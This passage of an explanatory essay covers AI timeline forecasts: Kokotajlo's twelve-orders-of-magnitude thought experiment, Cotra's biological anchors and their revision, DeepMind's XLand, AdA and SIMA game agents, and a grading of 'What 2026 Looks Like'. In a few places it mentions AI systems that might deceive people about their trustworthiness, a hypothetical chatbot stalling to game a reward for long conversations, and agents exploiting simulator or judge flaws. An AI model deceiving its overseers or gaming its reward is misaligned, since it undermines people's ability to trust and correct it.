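The 2022 formula from Hoffmann and colleagues rules this out. It gives GPT-3 a loss of about 2.00, and a quarter of that would be 0.50, far below the irreducible 1.69. For GPT-7 the formula gives:

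1.69 + 406.4 / (10^17)^0.34 + 410.7 / (10^17)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.0007 + 0.007 ≈ 1.70

So the loss would fall by only 15%. But the part of the loss that training can remove would shrink by a factor of 40, from 0.31 to 0.008, and nobody knows what abilities that would bring. The exact figures don't deserve much trust, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted them to text-only models about a million times smaller than GPT-7.

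The problem was already visible in the essay, where Kokotajlo wrote that increasing both parameters and training by four orders of magnitude would bring near-optimal text prediction. A near-optimal predictor has almost no avoidable loss left, so its loss can't keep falling as the 25% figure requires. GPT-7 might still be extraordinarily capable, but we couldn't tell from its loss how much better it would be than GPT-3.

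### How a 90% answer leads to 2040

Kokotajlo put the probability of TAI in this scenario at 90%. He would have said 99% based on his arguments alone, but he allowed for unknowns and for people who disagreed. Much of his confidence came from having five projects. If each independently had a 50% chance of producing TAI, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%. But their chances aren't independent, because OmegaStar and Amp would probably both fail if large networks stopped improving with scale.

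Cotra's median of about 10^35 FLOP corresponds to an answer of 50%. Raising this to 90% while keeping the shape of her distribution below 10^35 means multiplying every probability in that range by 1.8. The new median is the year in which her original forecast reached 50% / 1.8 ≈ 28%. Cotra gave 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, and a straight line between those points passes 28% in about 2040. Kokotajlo used a more cautious answer of 80%, which makes the factor 1.6, and also got a date shortly after 2040.

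He considered this a conservative estimate, because the method leaves an odd, abrupt drop in the distribution at exactly 10^35. Someone 90% sure that 10^35 is enough would probably put more weight on much smaller amounts too. The other inputs he tried changing in Cotra's spreadsheet mattered less. For instance, assuming that the price of compute would keep falling at its faster historical rate only brought the median forward to about 2045.

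### Objections to the thought experiment

A reviewer on LessWrong, where Kokotajlo published the essay, liked the question but complained that his examples describe inputs and leave readers to imagine the results, including what fifty thousand generations would be enough to achieve. People could already have tried Amp on a small scale with GPT-3. Running 5,000 scaffolds for 10,000 single-token calls each, over 5,000 generations, would have taken about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-3's training compute. The essay gives no reason to expect any particular result from that experiment, so it is hard to see why the larger one should produce TAI.

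Kokotajlo largely conceded this. He replied that he could have argued from scaling trends and from AlphaStar's skill at StarCraft, but the post was already long and he had hoped readers would attack specific designs. He was also uneasy about publishing sketches of powerful AI. He wrote that he could have made much the same point with six orders of magnitude more compute, and that he chose 12 partly to make the sketches less useful as a practical recipe.

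Zach Stein-Perlman, another reader, asked how agent-like OmegaStar would be, and how skill at games would let it automate research or take control of a company. Kokotajlo expected both OmegaStar and Amp to plan, understand their own situation and be able to deceive people about whether they were trustworthy. He suggested checking this by listing the skills such a system would need, then asking whether its training rewards those skills, whether the network is large enough to learn them and whether training lasts long enough. More compute helps with network size and training time, but it doesn't determine whether training rewards the right skills, which may be the hardest part for a goal-directed system.

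Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied the Neuromorph idea to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating them for a day, with 100 generations of 100 brains, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost around $3. Shah asked why, if the method works for people, no one had made a convincing worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify what each of its few neurons does, while a human brain has to learn most of its wiring. Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the cost would rise only to $300. Kokotajlo admitted that he hadn't read enough about worm simulations to settle the matter. He still gave Neuromorph better than even odds, though he thought it the least likely of the five to succeed.

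Another LessWrong reviewer thought the argument depended on someone obtaining a trillion times more compute within a short time. Kokotajlo said this was a misreading. Someone who becomes confident that 12 OOMs are enough has to take probability away from amounts above 12, and he argued that it should be spread over all the smaller amounts, including ones that developers might reach within a decade. He thought that if six OOMs were enough with 2020's ideas, TAI would arrive by 2030.

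This answer works only if the probability spreads out. The Amp design uses nearly the whole budget, so a sceptic could accept it as evidence that about 10^35 FLOP is enough and learn nothing about whether 10^29 is. If all the extra probability fell between 10^34 and 10^35, the median would move by less than one order of magnitude, or under three years at Cotra's growth rate. Kokotajlo based his case for smaller amounts on other evidence, mainly extrapolations in which language models match people at predicting text at around 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP. He suggested that people who already accepted 10^35 should argue about 10^29 instead.

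Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the risks of power-seeking AI, gave a 65% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough and a 25% chance that six would. Interpolating linearly between those answers gives a 50% chance at about ten OOMs. Kokotajlo entered that figure in a later model of AI progress and got a 50% chance of a singularity, or runaway technological change, by 2033. A forecaster could therefore be much less confident than Kokotajlo that 12 OOMs would be enough and still have short timelines.

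Most people who answered the essay's online poll agreed with Kokotajlo, but he later met several who gave less than 80%, and began a list of ways in which 12 OOMs might fall short. The first was that the scaling laws might break. GPT models had followed a steady line over about five OOMs, but the trend was not guaranteed to continue for another five. He gave a 20% chance that progress would level off within the next six OOMs, and tentatively an 80% chance that Amp would fail if it did, which implies a 16% chance of Amp failing for this reason. He expected OmegaStar to fail in that case too, and the other three to be less affected. The essay had already mentioned that TAI might need a special mental structure that only a blind search larger than Crystal Nights could find. A reader from the aerospace industry later pointed out that engineers often lack the measurements to make simulations accurate,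 for example on how propellant sloshes in weightlessness, and Kokotajlo agreed that this could undermine Skunkworks.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, 2022), the date Kokotajlo's argument had implied. She reached it partly by deciding that TAI would need less compute.

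Cotra had originally pictured a model that could do almost any remote job, especially in science. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. AI research also suits short-horizon training, because much of it is code that developers can test quickly. She hadn't seen good evidence that models could learn difficult new skills as efficiently as people, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would have to. She also found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, which equals two or three years of growth at the rate she assumed.

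The Chinchilla result had come out a few months earlier, and readers disagreed about whether it lengthened or shortened Cotra's forecast. She had assumed that training data should grow with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, while Chinchilla implied that it should grow in direct proportion. Her central estimate was a brain-sized network of 3 × 10^14 parameters. If TAI requires a network that large, then at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter it would need 6 × 10^15 tokens, about 270 times her median of 22 trillion examples, and would cost far more. But one commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that a much smaller network trained on more text might do as well, which would shorten the forecast. The commenter reasoned that an animal can't double its experience without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so brains may be larger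 than they would need to be with unlimited data.

### How Cotra's inputs fared

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with later measurements. Alexander, a blogger who had written about her model before, judged that she was close on spending and the price of compute, and so more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year but which turned out to be about 200%, a tripling every year.

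That error accounts for much of the gap. Correcting only the algorithmic rate in the shortcut above gives annual growth of 1.32 × 1.41 × 3 ≈ 5.6-fold, or 0.75 OOMs. At that rate, twelve OOMs take 16 years, and the date moves from 2051 to 2036. Alexander reports that effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, which would bring the date to about 2032. John Crox, whose comparison he relies on, put measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model and got 2030.

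Cotra had based her rate mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, with 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't yet measure their progress on a transformative task. This caution accounts for only part of the mistake, since even halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, far below 200%. Alexander's explanation is that gains come slowly on an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and much faster at the frontier.

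Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic trends. Readers also noticed it early, and one asked in the comments on her 2022 update whether efficiency was now doubling every year. A reader of Alexander's essay suggested a different explanation for the late date, that social pressure had already settled which forecasts looked respectable. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the answer seemed reasonable again. Nobody can check this, but her anchors and weights left plenty of room for such adjustments.

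The model also made her forecast look more certain than it was. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that she used single numbers for prices, spending and algorithms, so the final distribution left out uncertainty about them. The comment was right about the uncertainty, but it also predicted slower hardware progress and a later date for TAI. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, were even more sceptical. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model gave about 35% when run with their estimates of its inputs. They evidently doubted either the model or her compute requirements.

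Those requirements are harder to check than the growth rates. Alexander argues that the shortest horizon is now ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and still aren't transformative. But Cotra's horizon measures how much experience a model needs before it gets useful feedback in training, and that amount can be much shorter than the tasks it later performs. Her short-horizon hypothesis explicitly allowed for models that learn to plan over long periods without practising many long tasks.

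Developers are also still far from the Compute Fairy's budget. By 2025, the largest training runs had reached about 10^26 FLOP, roughly 2.5 OOMs above GPT-3. Efficiency tripling every year for five years adds another 2.4, for a total of about five of the 12 OOMs. Language models with tools and notes, which are like Amp without the evolutionary search, were already working as agents by then, but the economy was not doubling every two and a half years.

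## XLand: game-playing agents compared with GPT-1

In July 2021, four months after Kokotajlo imagined OmegaStar learning thousands of video games, DeepMind announced a real system using a similar idea on a far smaller scale. Its agents practised about 700,000 games in a simulated 3D environment called XLand and could then play many games they had never seen. Kokotajlo compared them with GPT-1 and predicted that a goal-directed equivalent of GPT-3 was two papers away.

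### Worlds, games and goals

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the other players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps at different heights, where a program scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Players can carry objects, and each player has one of two gadgets. The first freezes an object for five seconds. The second makes an object or another player vanish for three seconds, then reappear where it started.

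The game gives each player a goal. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built the goals from simple relations that are either true or false at any moment: being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it. Relations joined by "and" make an option, and options joined by "or" make a goal. For example:

(I hold a black cube AND I see an opponent) OR (the yellow sphere is on the red floor)

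A player earns one point for every time step in which all the relations in at least one option are true. If a true relation counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the rule is:

reward = the highest value among the options, where an option's value is the lowest value among its relations

A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the maximum score is 900. In hide and seek, each player's goal has only one relation. The seeker's is "I see the opponent", and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". A goal can have up to three options of three relations each, chosen from about 200 relations, so there are more than 10^18 different goals.

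The agent sees the world through a first-person camera. It receives its own goal but not the other players' goals, and it doesn't see its score while playing, so it has to work out from the camera image whether it has succeeded. DeepMind's announcement described the goals as text, but the agents received them as coded lists of relations and could not understand English.

### Choosing tasks and breeding agents

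The agents learned by reinforcement learning, without any recordings of human play. Random tasks taught them poorly because most were too easy or impossibly hard for a beginner. DeepMind therefore tested each new task before using it. The agent and a control player that pressed buttons at random each played it ten times. The task went into training only if the agent rarely scored highly but usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. One possible setting would reject any task on which the agent scored more than 450 even once. As the agent improved, the tasks it trained on became harder.

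Nobody knew the best cut-offs for these tests in advance, and they probably changed during training. So DeepMind trained several agents side by side, each with its own cut-offs, and regularly compared them in pairs on a separate set of tasks. If one agent was at least as good as the other at every level of difficulty measured, and better at one or more, its network and cut-offs replaced the other agent's, with small random changes to the cut-offs.

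DeepMind also replaced the whole population four times. Each new generation began with fresh networks that imitated the best agent of the previous generation before learning on their own. In the first two generations, an agent earned rewards for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This encouraged exploration, because under the normal rule an agent that is already earning points risks losing them if it touches anything.

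DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each fifth-generation agent played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, covering 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps. At 7.5 steps a second, that is about 850 years of play. When Stooke and colleagues switched off task selection in a test resembling the third generation, the agents' score on their weaker games fell by about 65%.

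### What the agents could do

The main test had 11,746 tasks, made from games and worlds that the agents had never trained on.

| Result on unseen tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one point | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

These scores are relative to the best combination of DeepMind's earlier agents on the same game. A median of 112% means that the new agent usually beat the old ones, but it doesn't show how close the agent came to perfect play. The 10th percentile of 82% shows that it was rarely much worse than they were. It scored nothing on 5% of tasks, nearly all of which were impossible for people too, such as making an opponent pick something up. DeepMind concluded that its agents could score at least one point, out of a possible 900, on every task that a person could solve.

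The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, and these give a better picture of the agents' behaviour. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never came up in training. It threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another, it had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent shuffled the cubes for most of a minute, stopped to look at them several times, and left them alone once they were in the right places.

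Stooke and colleagues also changed the goal partway through each of 500 simple tasks, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as one that started with the new goal. It was goal-directed, but it pursued only goals it was given.

Other handwritten tasks defeated it completely:

- When an object lay across a chasm, the agent had to build a ramp over the gap. It fell in and couldn't get out. The training worlds had no inescapable pits.
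- It could sometimes improvise one ramp, but never managed tasks that needed several to climb from floor to floor.
- In one task, the other player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent only had to lead it to a particular floor. It never tried this. To discover the solution, it would have had to experiment with the other player's behaviour.

Half an hour of extra training fixed the last of these failures. On a selection of the handwritten tasks, the agent scored 39% of the maximum without further training and 77% after 100 million steps of practice on each task. A new network given the same practice scored 9% and got no points on most of the tasks. DeepMind's computers ran the 100 million steps in half an hour, but at normal speed, learning one of these two-minute games would take about five months of play.

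### Kokotajlo's forecast

Kokotajlo posted the announcement on LessWrong before he had read the paper. His first comment was "It's what I would have predicted, but that's scary, given my timelines." After reading the paper, he called XLand "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI", a proof of concept. He predicted that two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more compute would bring the goal-directed equivalent of GPT-3. He gave no date for this, but when a reader asked about his timelines, he answered 50% by 2030.

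This claim was more modest than it may sound, because Kokotajlo counted even GPT-3 as AGI because it was so general. He considered the XLand agents "extremely crappy" AGI, with a much narrower range than a person's and little skill within it. He predicted a system as general as GPT-3 that would also pursue goals, and expected human-level AI some unknown time later.

Outside estimates complicate the comparison because they suggest that XLand's agent was smaller than GPT-1 but used far more training compute. Marius Hobbhahn estimated that the agent's network had 3.5 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-1. Anson Ho estimated the training compute at 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is at least 400 times GPT-1's and a quarter of GPT-3's.

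The usual rule for language models gives 6 × 3.5 million × 200 billion ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 20,000 times less than Ho's estimate. The gap exists partly because a network for images can apply the same parameters to many patches of each picture, and partly because DeepMind trained whole populations of agents over five generations. Whatever the exact total, game-playing agents needed far more compute per parameter than language models did. "A few OOMs more" compute than XLand used would have been well beyond GPT-3's.

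Readers also disagreed about which GPT model to compare XLand to. One thought it was perhaps three-quarters as significant as GPT-3, and another put it slightly above GPT-2. If XLand was already at the level of GPT-2, an equivalent of GPT-3 was one step away, instead of the two steps implied by the comparison with GPT-1. Forecasters could compare the language models by their falling prediction error, but XLand's main scores only compared one agent with DeepMind's other agents, so there was no similar trend to extrapolate.

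### The objections on LessWrong

The most detailed objections came from a commenter who found the work interesting but thought the title's "generally capable" was an overstatement. Gravity, movement and the behaviour of objects were the same in every world, and only the landscape, the other players and the goal changed. The commenter thought an agent that could cope with unfamiliar physics on its first attempt would have been a much bigger achievement.

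Kokotajlo replied that humans and their ancestors also evolved under a single set of physical laws. He added that an AI wouldn't need to discover new laws, or even control a robot, to be dangerous. The commenter answered that the main claim made for the agents was that they succeeded on new tasks, so it was fair to ask how much of each task was new. The physics wasn't, because the agents had trained under it for all 200 billion steps. People do learn things that evolution never taught them, as a Bronze Age blacksmith had to learn how metals behave. A dangerous AI would also need to learn about unfamiliar parts of the world, including human behaviour.

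The commenter next complained that the goal language can only describe goals about particular named things. "And", "or" and "not" can produce an enormous number of these goals, but the language has no general way to say "every sphere is next to some cube", which requires first-order logic. Kokotajlo offered to bet that agents with networks ten times larger, trained for ten times as long in an environment with first-order goals, would do decently. The commenter was tempted but pointed out that nobody could settle the bet unless DeepMind ran that exact experiment.

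A later reader made a related criticism after noticing that DeepMind had built the structure of the goals into the network. The network separately estimated how promising each option was, and it switched to another option when that option's estimate rose. In one of DeepMind's examples, an agent carrying a pyramid to an orange floor sees a yellow sphere and takes the pyramid there instead. This apparent change of plan is less impressive because the network's designers provided the parts for comparing options.

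The commenter also doubted that the agents planned, since they seemed to try vaguely relevant things until the goal was met. Recognising success is fairly easy once an agent can interpret the picture, since the simulator checks the goal with ordinary handwritten code. Kokotajlo agreed that the agents weren't exactly smart and followed simple strategies, but he thought those strategies were human-like and could easily imagine them improving smoothly with larger networks and more varied training. Another reader pointed out that trial and error is harder than it sounds, because the agent has to apply it to the right objects, use it when it has no better idea and stop as soon as something works.

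I think the planning objection is the strongest of these, because getting one slab into place by luck is poor evidence that the same agent could build three ramps in a row.

 DeepMind's own tests point the same way: the agent failed whenever a task needed several ramps.

### How much an expected result should change a forecast

Kokotajlo's first comment seems odd, because the result shouldn't worry him if he had expected it. A calculation with two hypotheses and invented numbers shows how much the result should have changed his mind.

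Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in short timelines and gives long timelines the other 20%. Suppose also that a result like XLand had a 90% chance of appearing by mid-2021 if timelines are short, and a 60% chance if they are long. Before the announcement, the forecaster's probability of seeing such a result is:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84

By Bayes' rule, the probability of short timelines after the announcement is the share of this total that comes from the short-timelines case:

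0.72 / 0.84 ≈ 0.86

So the forecaster moves from 80% to 86%. If DeepMind had tried and failed, the same rule would give (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.5, a much larger change. The average of the two results, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is the original 80%, since 0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.5 ≈ 0.80. Good news for a hypothesis raises a forecaster's confidence less when the forecaster already expected it.

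Kokotajlo's alarm is compatible with a small update. Someone who is 80% sure of something frightening already has good reason to be frightened, and still does at 86%. The announcement also ruled out the failure that would have been reassuring.

The result matters more if people with long timelines would have been surprised by it. If its probability under long timelines was 10% instead of 60%, the forecaster moves from 80% to 97%, and a sceptic who started at 20% moves to 69%. At 60%, the sceptic only reaches 27%. There are good reasons to prefer the 60% figure. DeepMind's agents had already beaten professionals at StarCraft, most of the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and laboratories tend to publish experiments that work. A sceptic could therefore have expected agents to generalise within XLand. Steady improvement with scale, or success outside XLand, would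 have been stronger evidence for Kokotajlo's view.

### AdA: a larger agent with changing rules

DeepMind's next XLand agent provided some of that evidence. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli et al., 2023) introduced AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, and added rules that changed from task to task. For instance, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple pyramid appear. The agent often couldn't see the rules and had to discover them by experiment, and some combinations destroyed objects it needed. The changing rules partly answered the objection about fixed physics, though gravity and movement stayed the same. The objection about the goal language still stood, because the goals became simpler, each using only one relation or its opposite.

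AdA played each task several times in a row, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but the agent kept its memory and could use what it had just learned. It learned during the test without changing its parameters, much as GPT-3 picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Unlike the first XLand agents, AdA could also see the reward it had just earned.

To compare AdA with people, the researchers recruited 100 players, gave them 23 practice tasks and tested them on 30 handwritten ones. Both AdA and the players improved over a handful of trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply, which is the basis for the claim that it adapts at human speed. The claim doesn't cover preparation time, and this version of AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play. People also solved some tasks that AdA couldn't. In one, the player had to bring two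 objects together, but touching either object destroyed it, so the player had to push them with a third. AdA did better than people on a fiddly task that required combining eight objects on top of a plateau.

The scaling results were the closest thing to the GPT curves. Bauer and colleagues trained seven networks, from 41 million to 533 million parameters, and found that the gap between an agent's score and a full score shrank roughly as a power law:

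1 − score ≈ constant / size^exponent

A longer memory helped in a similar way. However, these trends cover a short range. The researchers measured a network's size by its Transformer, which ranged from 6 million to 265 million parameters, a factor of 44 (about 1.6 OOMs), whereas the eight versions of GPT-3 covered a factor of 1,400.

These gains appeared when all the networks trained for the same number of steps, with larger ones using more compute per step. At equal total compute, performance peaked at 141 million parameters and fell for larger networks. The researchers suspected that inefficient software was part of the cause, and when they counted only the compute used for learning, larger networks still performed better. The largest network did worse than a much smaller one unless it began by imitating an already trained agent. In a test with every task set in an empty room, making the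 networks larger eventually made them worse.

That last result points to a difference between games and text. OpenAI could train a larger GPT on more of the internet, which already contained a huge variety of problems. DeepMind had to create the variety in XLand, and an environment that is too simple limits what a larger agent can learn.

AdA was therefore a mixed result for Kokotajlo's forecast. It had about 150 times as many parameters as the 2021 agent and dealt with one of the main objections. But it doesn't seem to have used the extra orders of magnitude of compute he forecast. The paper's figures imply about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the largest network's full run, less than Ho's estimate for the original XLand agents. The two totals may count different things, but they don't suggest a large increase.

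### SIMA and SIMA 2: adding a language model

DeepMind's SIMA agents took a different approach to general game playing. The first, from 2024, followed hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", in commercial video games. It played from the screen image using a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It learned English from the descriptions and instructions that accompanied its training games, so it often failed when the wording or surroundings were unfamiliar.

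*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) replaced much of this system with Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. The team trained Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Gemini, to imitate recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where success could be checked automatically. SIMA 2 can work out that "the house colored like a ripe tomato" is the red one, and it understood an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an order to chop down a tree. XLand's goal language couldn't express either instruction.

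In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. Some of those limits were as short as three seconds, and the players did better without them. SIMA 2 was weaker at combat and gathering resources.

The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had never practised. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, its success rate was more than ten percentage points above its predecessor's. People new to these games succeeded on 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks at their first attempt. The team thought SIMA 2 was approaching that level, but warned against reading too much into the comparison. People usually failed because they ran out of time, whereas the agent usually failed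 because it explored badly. People also improve within two or three tasks, so the team counted only their first attempts.

Gemini's knowledge was not enough to play the games well. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by 8% on a coding test, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science.

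Whether Kokotajlo's forecast came true depends on what counts as the next paper. AdA continued the XLand method and improved on its results, but it was not a GPT-3 for agents. SIMA 2 fits that description better, since it accepts new tasks in ordinary language and attempts them in unfamiliar games, with uneven success. But much of its breadth came from a language model, so it belongs to the GPT line at least as much as to XLand's. Its success is therefore weak evidence that larger XLand agents would have gained the same abilities without a language model.

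Some readers had predicted this in 2021. One, who had worked on simpler training environments at OpenAI, thought that XLand's approach would be too expensive to extend to the real world. Realistic simulators are hard to build, agents exploit their flaws, and an agent that starts from nothing has to learn every fact by trial and error. The reader suggested giving the agent a pretrained language model and stating its goals in English.

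XLand's way of choosing tasks has lasted better than its small, specially designed network. So that SIMA 2 could improve in a new game without human demonstrations, Gemini proposed tasks the agent could probably manage, watched recordings of its attempts and scored them out of 100. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. In XLand, a program could check every goal because the designers had defined all the relations in advance. A language model can judge goals that aren't built from predefined relations, but the agent may then learn behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly.

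## "What 2026 Looks Like": a year-by-year forecast and its results

In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed and shortly after comparing XLand with GPT-1, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a forecast written as a history. It covers 2022 to 2026 year by year, beginning with chatbots that are fun but erratic and ending with AI assistants that do useful work. When Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027, came out in 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said of the earlier one, "He got it all right", and then listed several exceptions.

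### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He contrasted this with most fiction, in which the writer picks an ending and arranges events to reach it. For prices and algorithms he mostly adapted Cotra's trends, assuming about 50% faster progress in the near term than she expected and slightly lower spending. Elsewhere he had to make things up. At several points he thought his next step was implausible but kept it because he couldn't think of a better one.

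A story like this is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If each of the five years had a 50% chance of going roughly as written, given that the earlier years had, the chance of the whole story doing so would be 0.5^5, or about 3%. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and he asked anyone who later criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed forecast of their own from 2021.

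In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo what a year-by-year story offers that ordinary forecasting doesn't. He answered that it complements forecasts that give dates and probabilities. Trying to fill in the steps makes some possibilities harder to believe and others easier.

### The predicted route to agents

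In Kokotajlo's forecast for 2022, companies fine-tune large models as chatbots, and developers build the first scaffolds and libraries of reusable prompts. People hope for an assistant that can shop online or build a professor's website, but nothing available is very useful. By 2023, the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Investors put a lot of money into startups, but most of the startups' apps don't work.

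In the forecast for 2024, some of those apps start working, while developers refine existing models instead of training bigger ones. Kokotajlo put the largest training run at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 160 times GPT-3's compute. His parameter counts are less consistent, because he had no substantially bigger models appearing in 2024 but described the models of 2025 as already having trillions of parameters.

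The forecast's 2024 models are still poor agents. Some scaffolds have a model write notes to itself for its next pass, but the model gets distracted and the notes end in gibberish. Even a small error rate could cause this. A model with a 99% chance of staying on course at each step gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time, while one with a 99.9% chance gets through 90% of the time. When a system pursues the wrong goal, the error is obvious. For example, a chatbot rewarded for long conversations starts stalling, so its developers change the reward.

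The breakthrough comes in 2025 through Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Developers combine a pretrained model with other learned parts in a scaffold and train the whole system with RL. Practising only against other AIs might teach it tricks that fail against people, so the developers build a website where it can play many humans. Elsewhere, developers let models run longer before answering. Safety researchers set traps in which treachery would seem to benefit a model, but the results are confusing because people can get the same models to say almost anything.

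In the forecast for 2026, the technique developed for Diplomacy produces working assistants. Developers train larger models on more games, and users can play a video game with an assistant that also chats intelligently about it. Other assistants order toothpaste or do serious work for businesses. The stock market goes "crazy" about AI, but economic growth doesn't accelerate.

### The 2025 grading

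A LessWrong user named Jonny graded the years 2022 to 2024 in February 2025. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), he picked out 35 claims and gave each a score for correctness: 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. He also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Multiplying the two gives a claim's "smartness":

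smartness = correctness × difficulty

| Year | Claims graded | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All years | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The totals row in the original post has 8 and 6 instead of 9 and 7, an adding mistake.)

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's forecast builds on guesses about the year before. Jonny gave the average correctness as 1.43 out of 2, though the counts in the table give (19 × 2 + 9 × 1) / 35 ≈ 1.34. Average smartness was 3.37 out of 10. The research group Arb had earlier used the same scale to score the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

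The smartness score favours bold forecasters because a wrong claim scores zero, however wild it was. Someone who makes ten claims of difficulty 5 and gets three right averages 3, while someone who gets ten claims of difficulty 1 all right averages 2.

Jonny called the compute figure for 2024 one of the most impressive predictions. He had first checked it against a model trained with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 14 times less than predicted. A reader then pointed him to xAI's Grok-2, which used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of two of the prediction. He was also impressed by the prediction that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within about a year.

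Predictions about technology were generally more accurate than predictions about society. Jonny thought the worst predictions were that the hype would fade in 2024 because chatbots had already reached most of the people who wanted them, and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Kokotajlo also devoted much of the essay to AI propaganda and censorship, which he predicted would split the internet into ideological territories by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about this, though he was still unsure how much hidden influence there was.

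Jonny found the essay too pessimistic about capabilities, though Kokotajlo later admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. Adoption also exceeded his forecast. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and more than a billion people now use AI.

These scores rest on roughly an hour's work by one person, based mostly on intuition and a few quick searches. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, commented on the scores but didn't check them all carefully. Other graders might well have reached different totals. Jonny rated the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the best, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones. Jonny also had OpenAI's o3-mini score the claims for 2022 and 2023, and its correctness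 scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, which explains part of the gap.

The choice of claims also matters. "The hype is building" counts as much as the compute estimate, and several claims may depend on a single guess, such as continued investment in large models. The 35 claims therefore provide less evidence than 35 independent forecasts would.

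### How language models became agents

The grading stopped before the years in which Kokotajlo expected agents to succeed. He told Collier he had been right that agents in 2025 would browse the web and work for long periods, but "totally wrong" about how developers would build them. He had assumed that developers would train language models on games, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead.

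In a typical coding task, the model uses a scaffold to read files and run commands over many steps as it repairs faulty software. A program then tests the repair. If the tests pass, training reinforces the whole attempt, including useful intermediate steps such as rereading an error message. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one. For web research, developers can set questions whose answers they already know.

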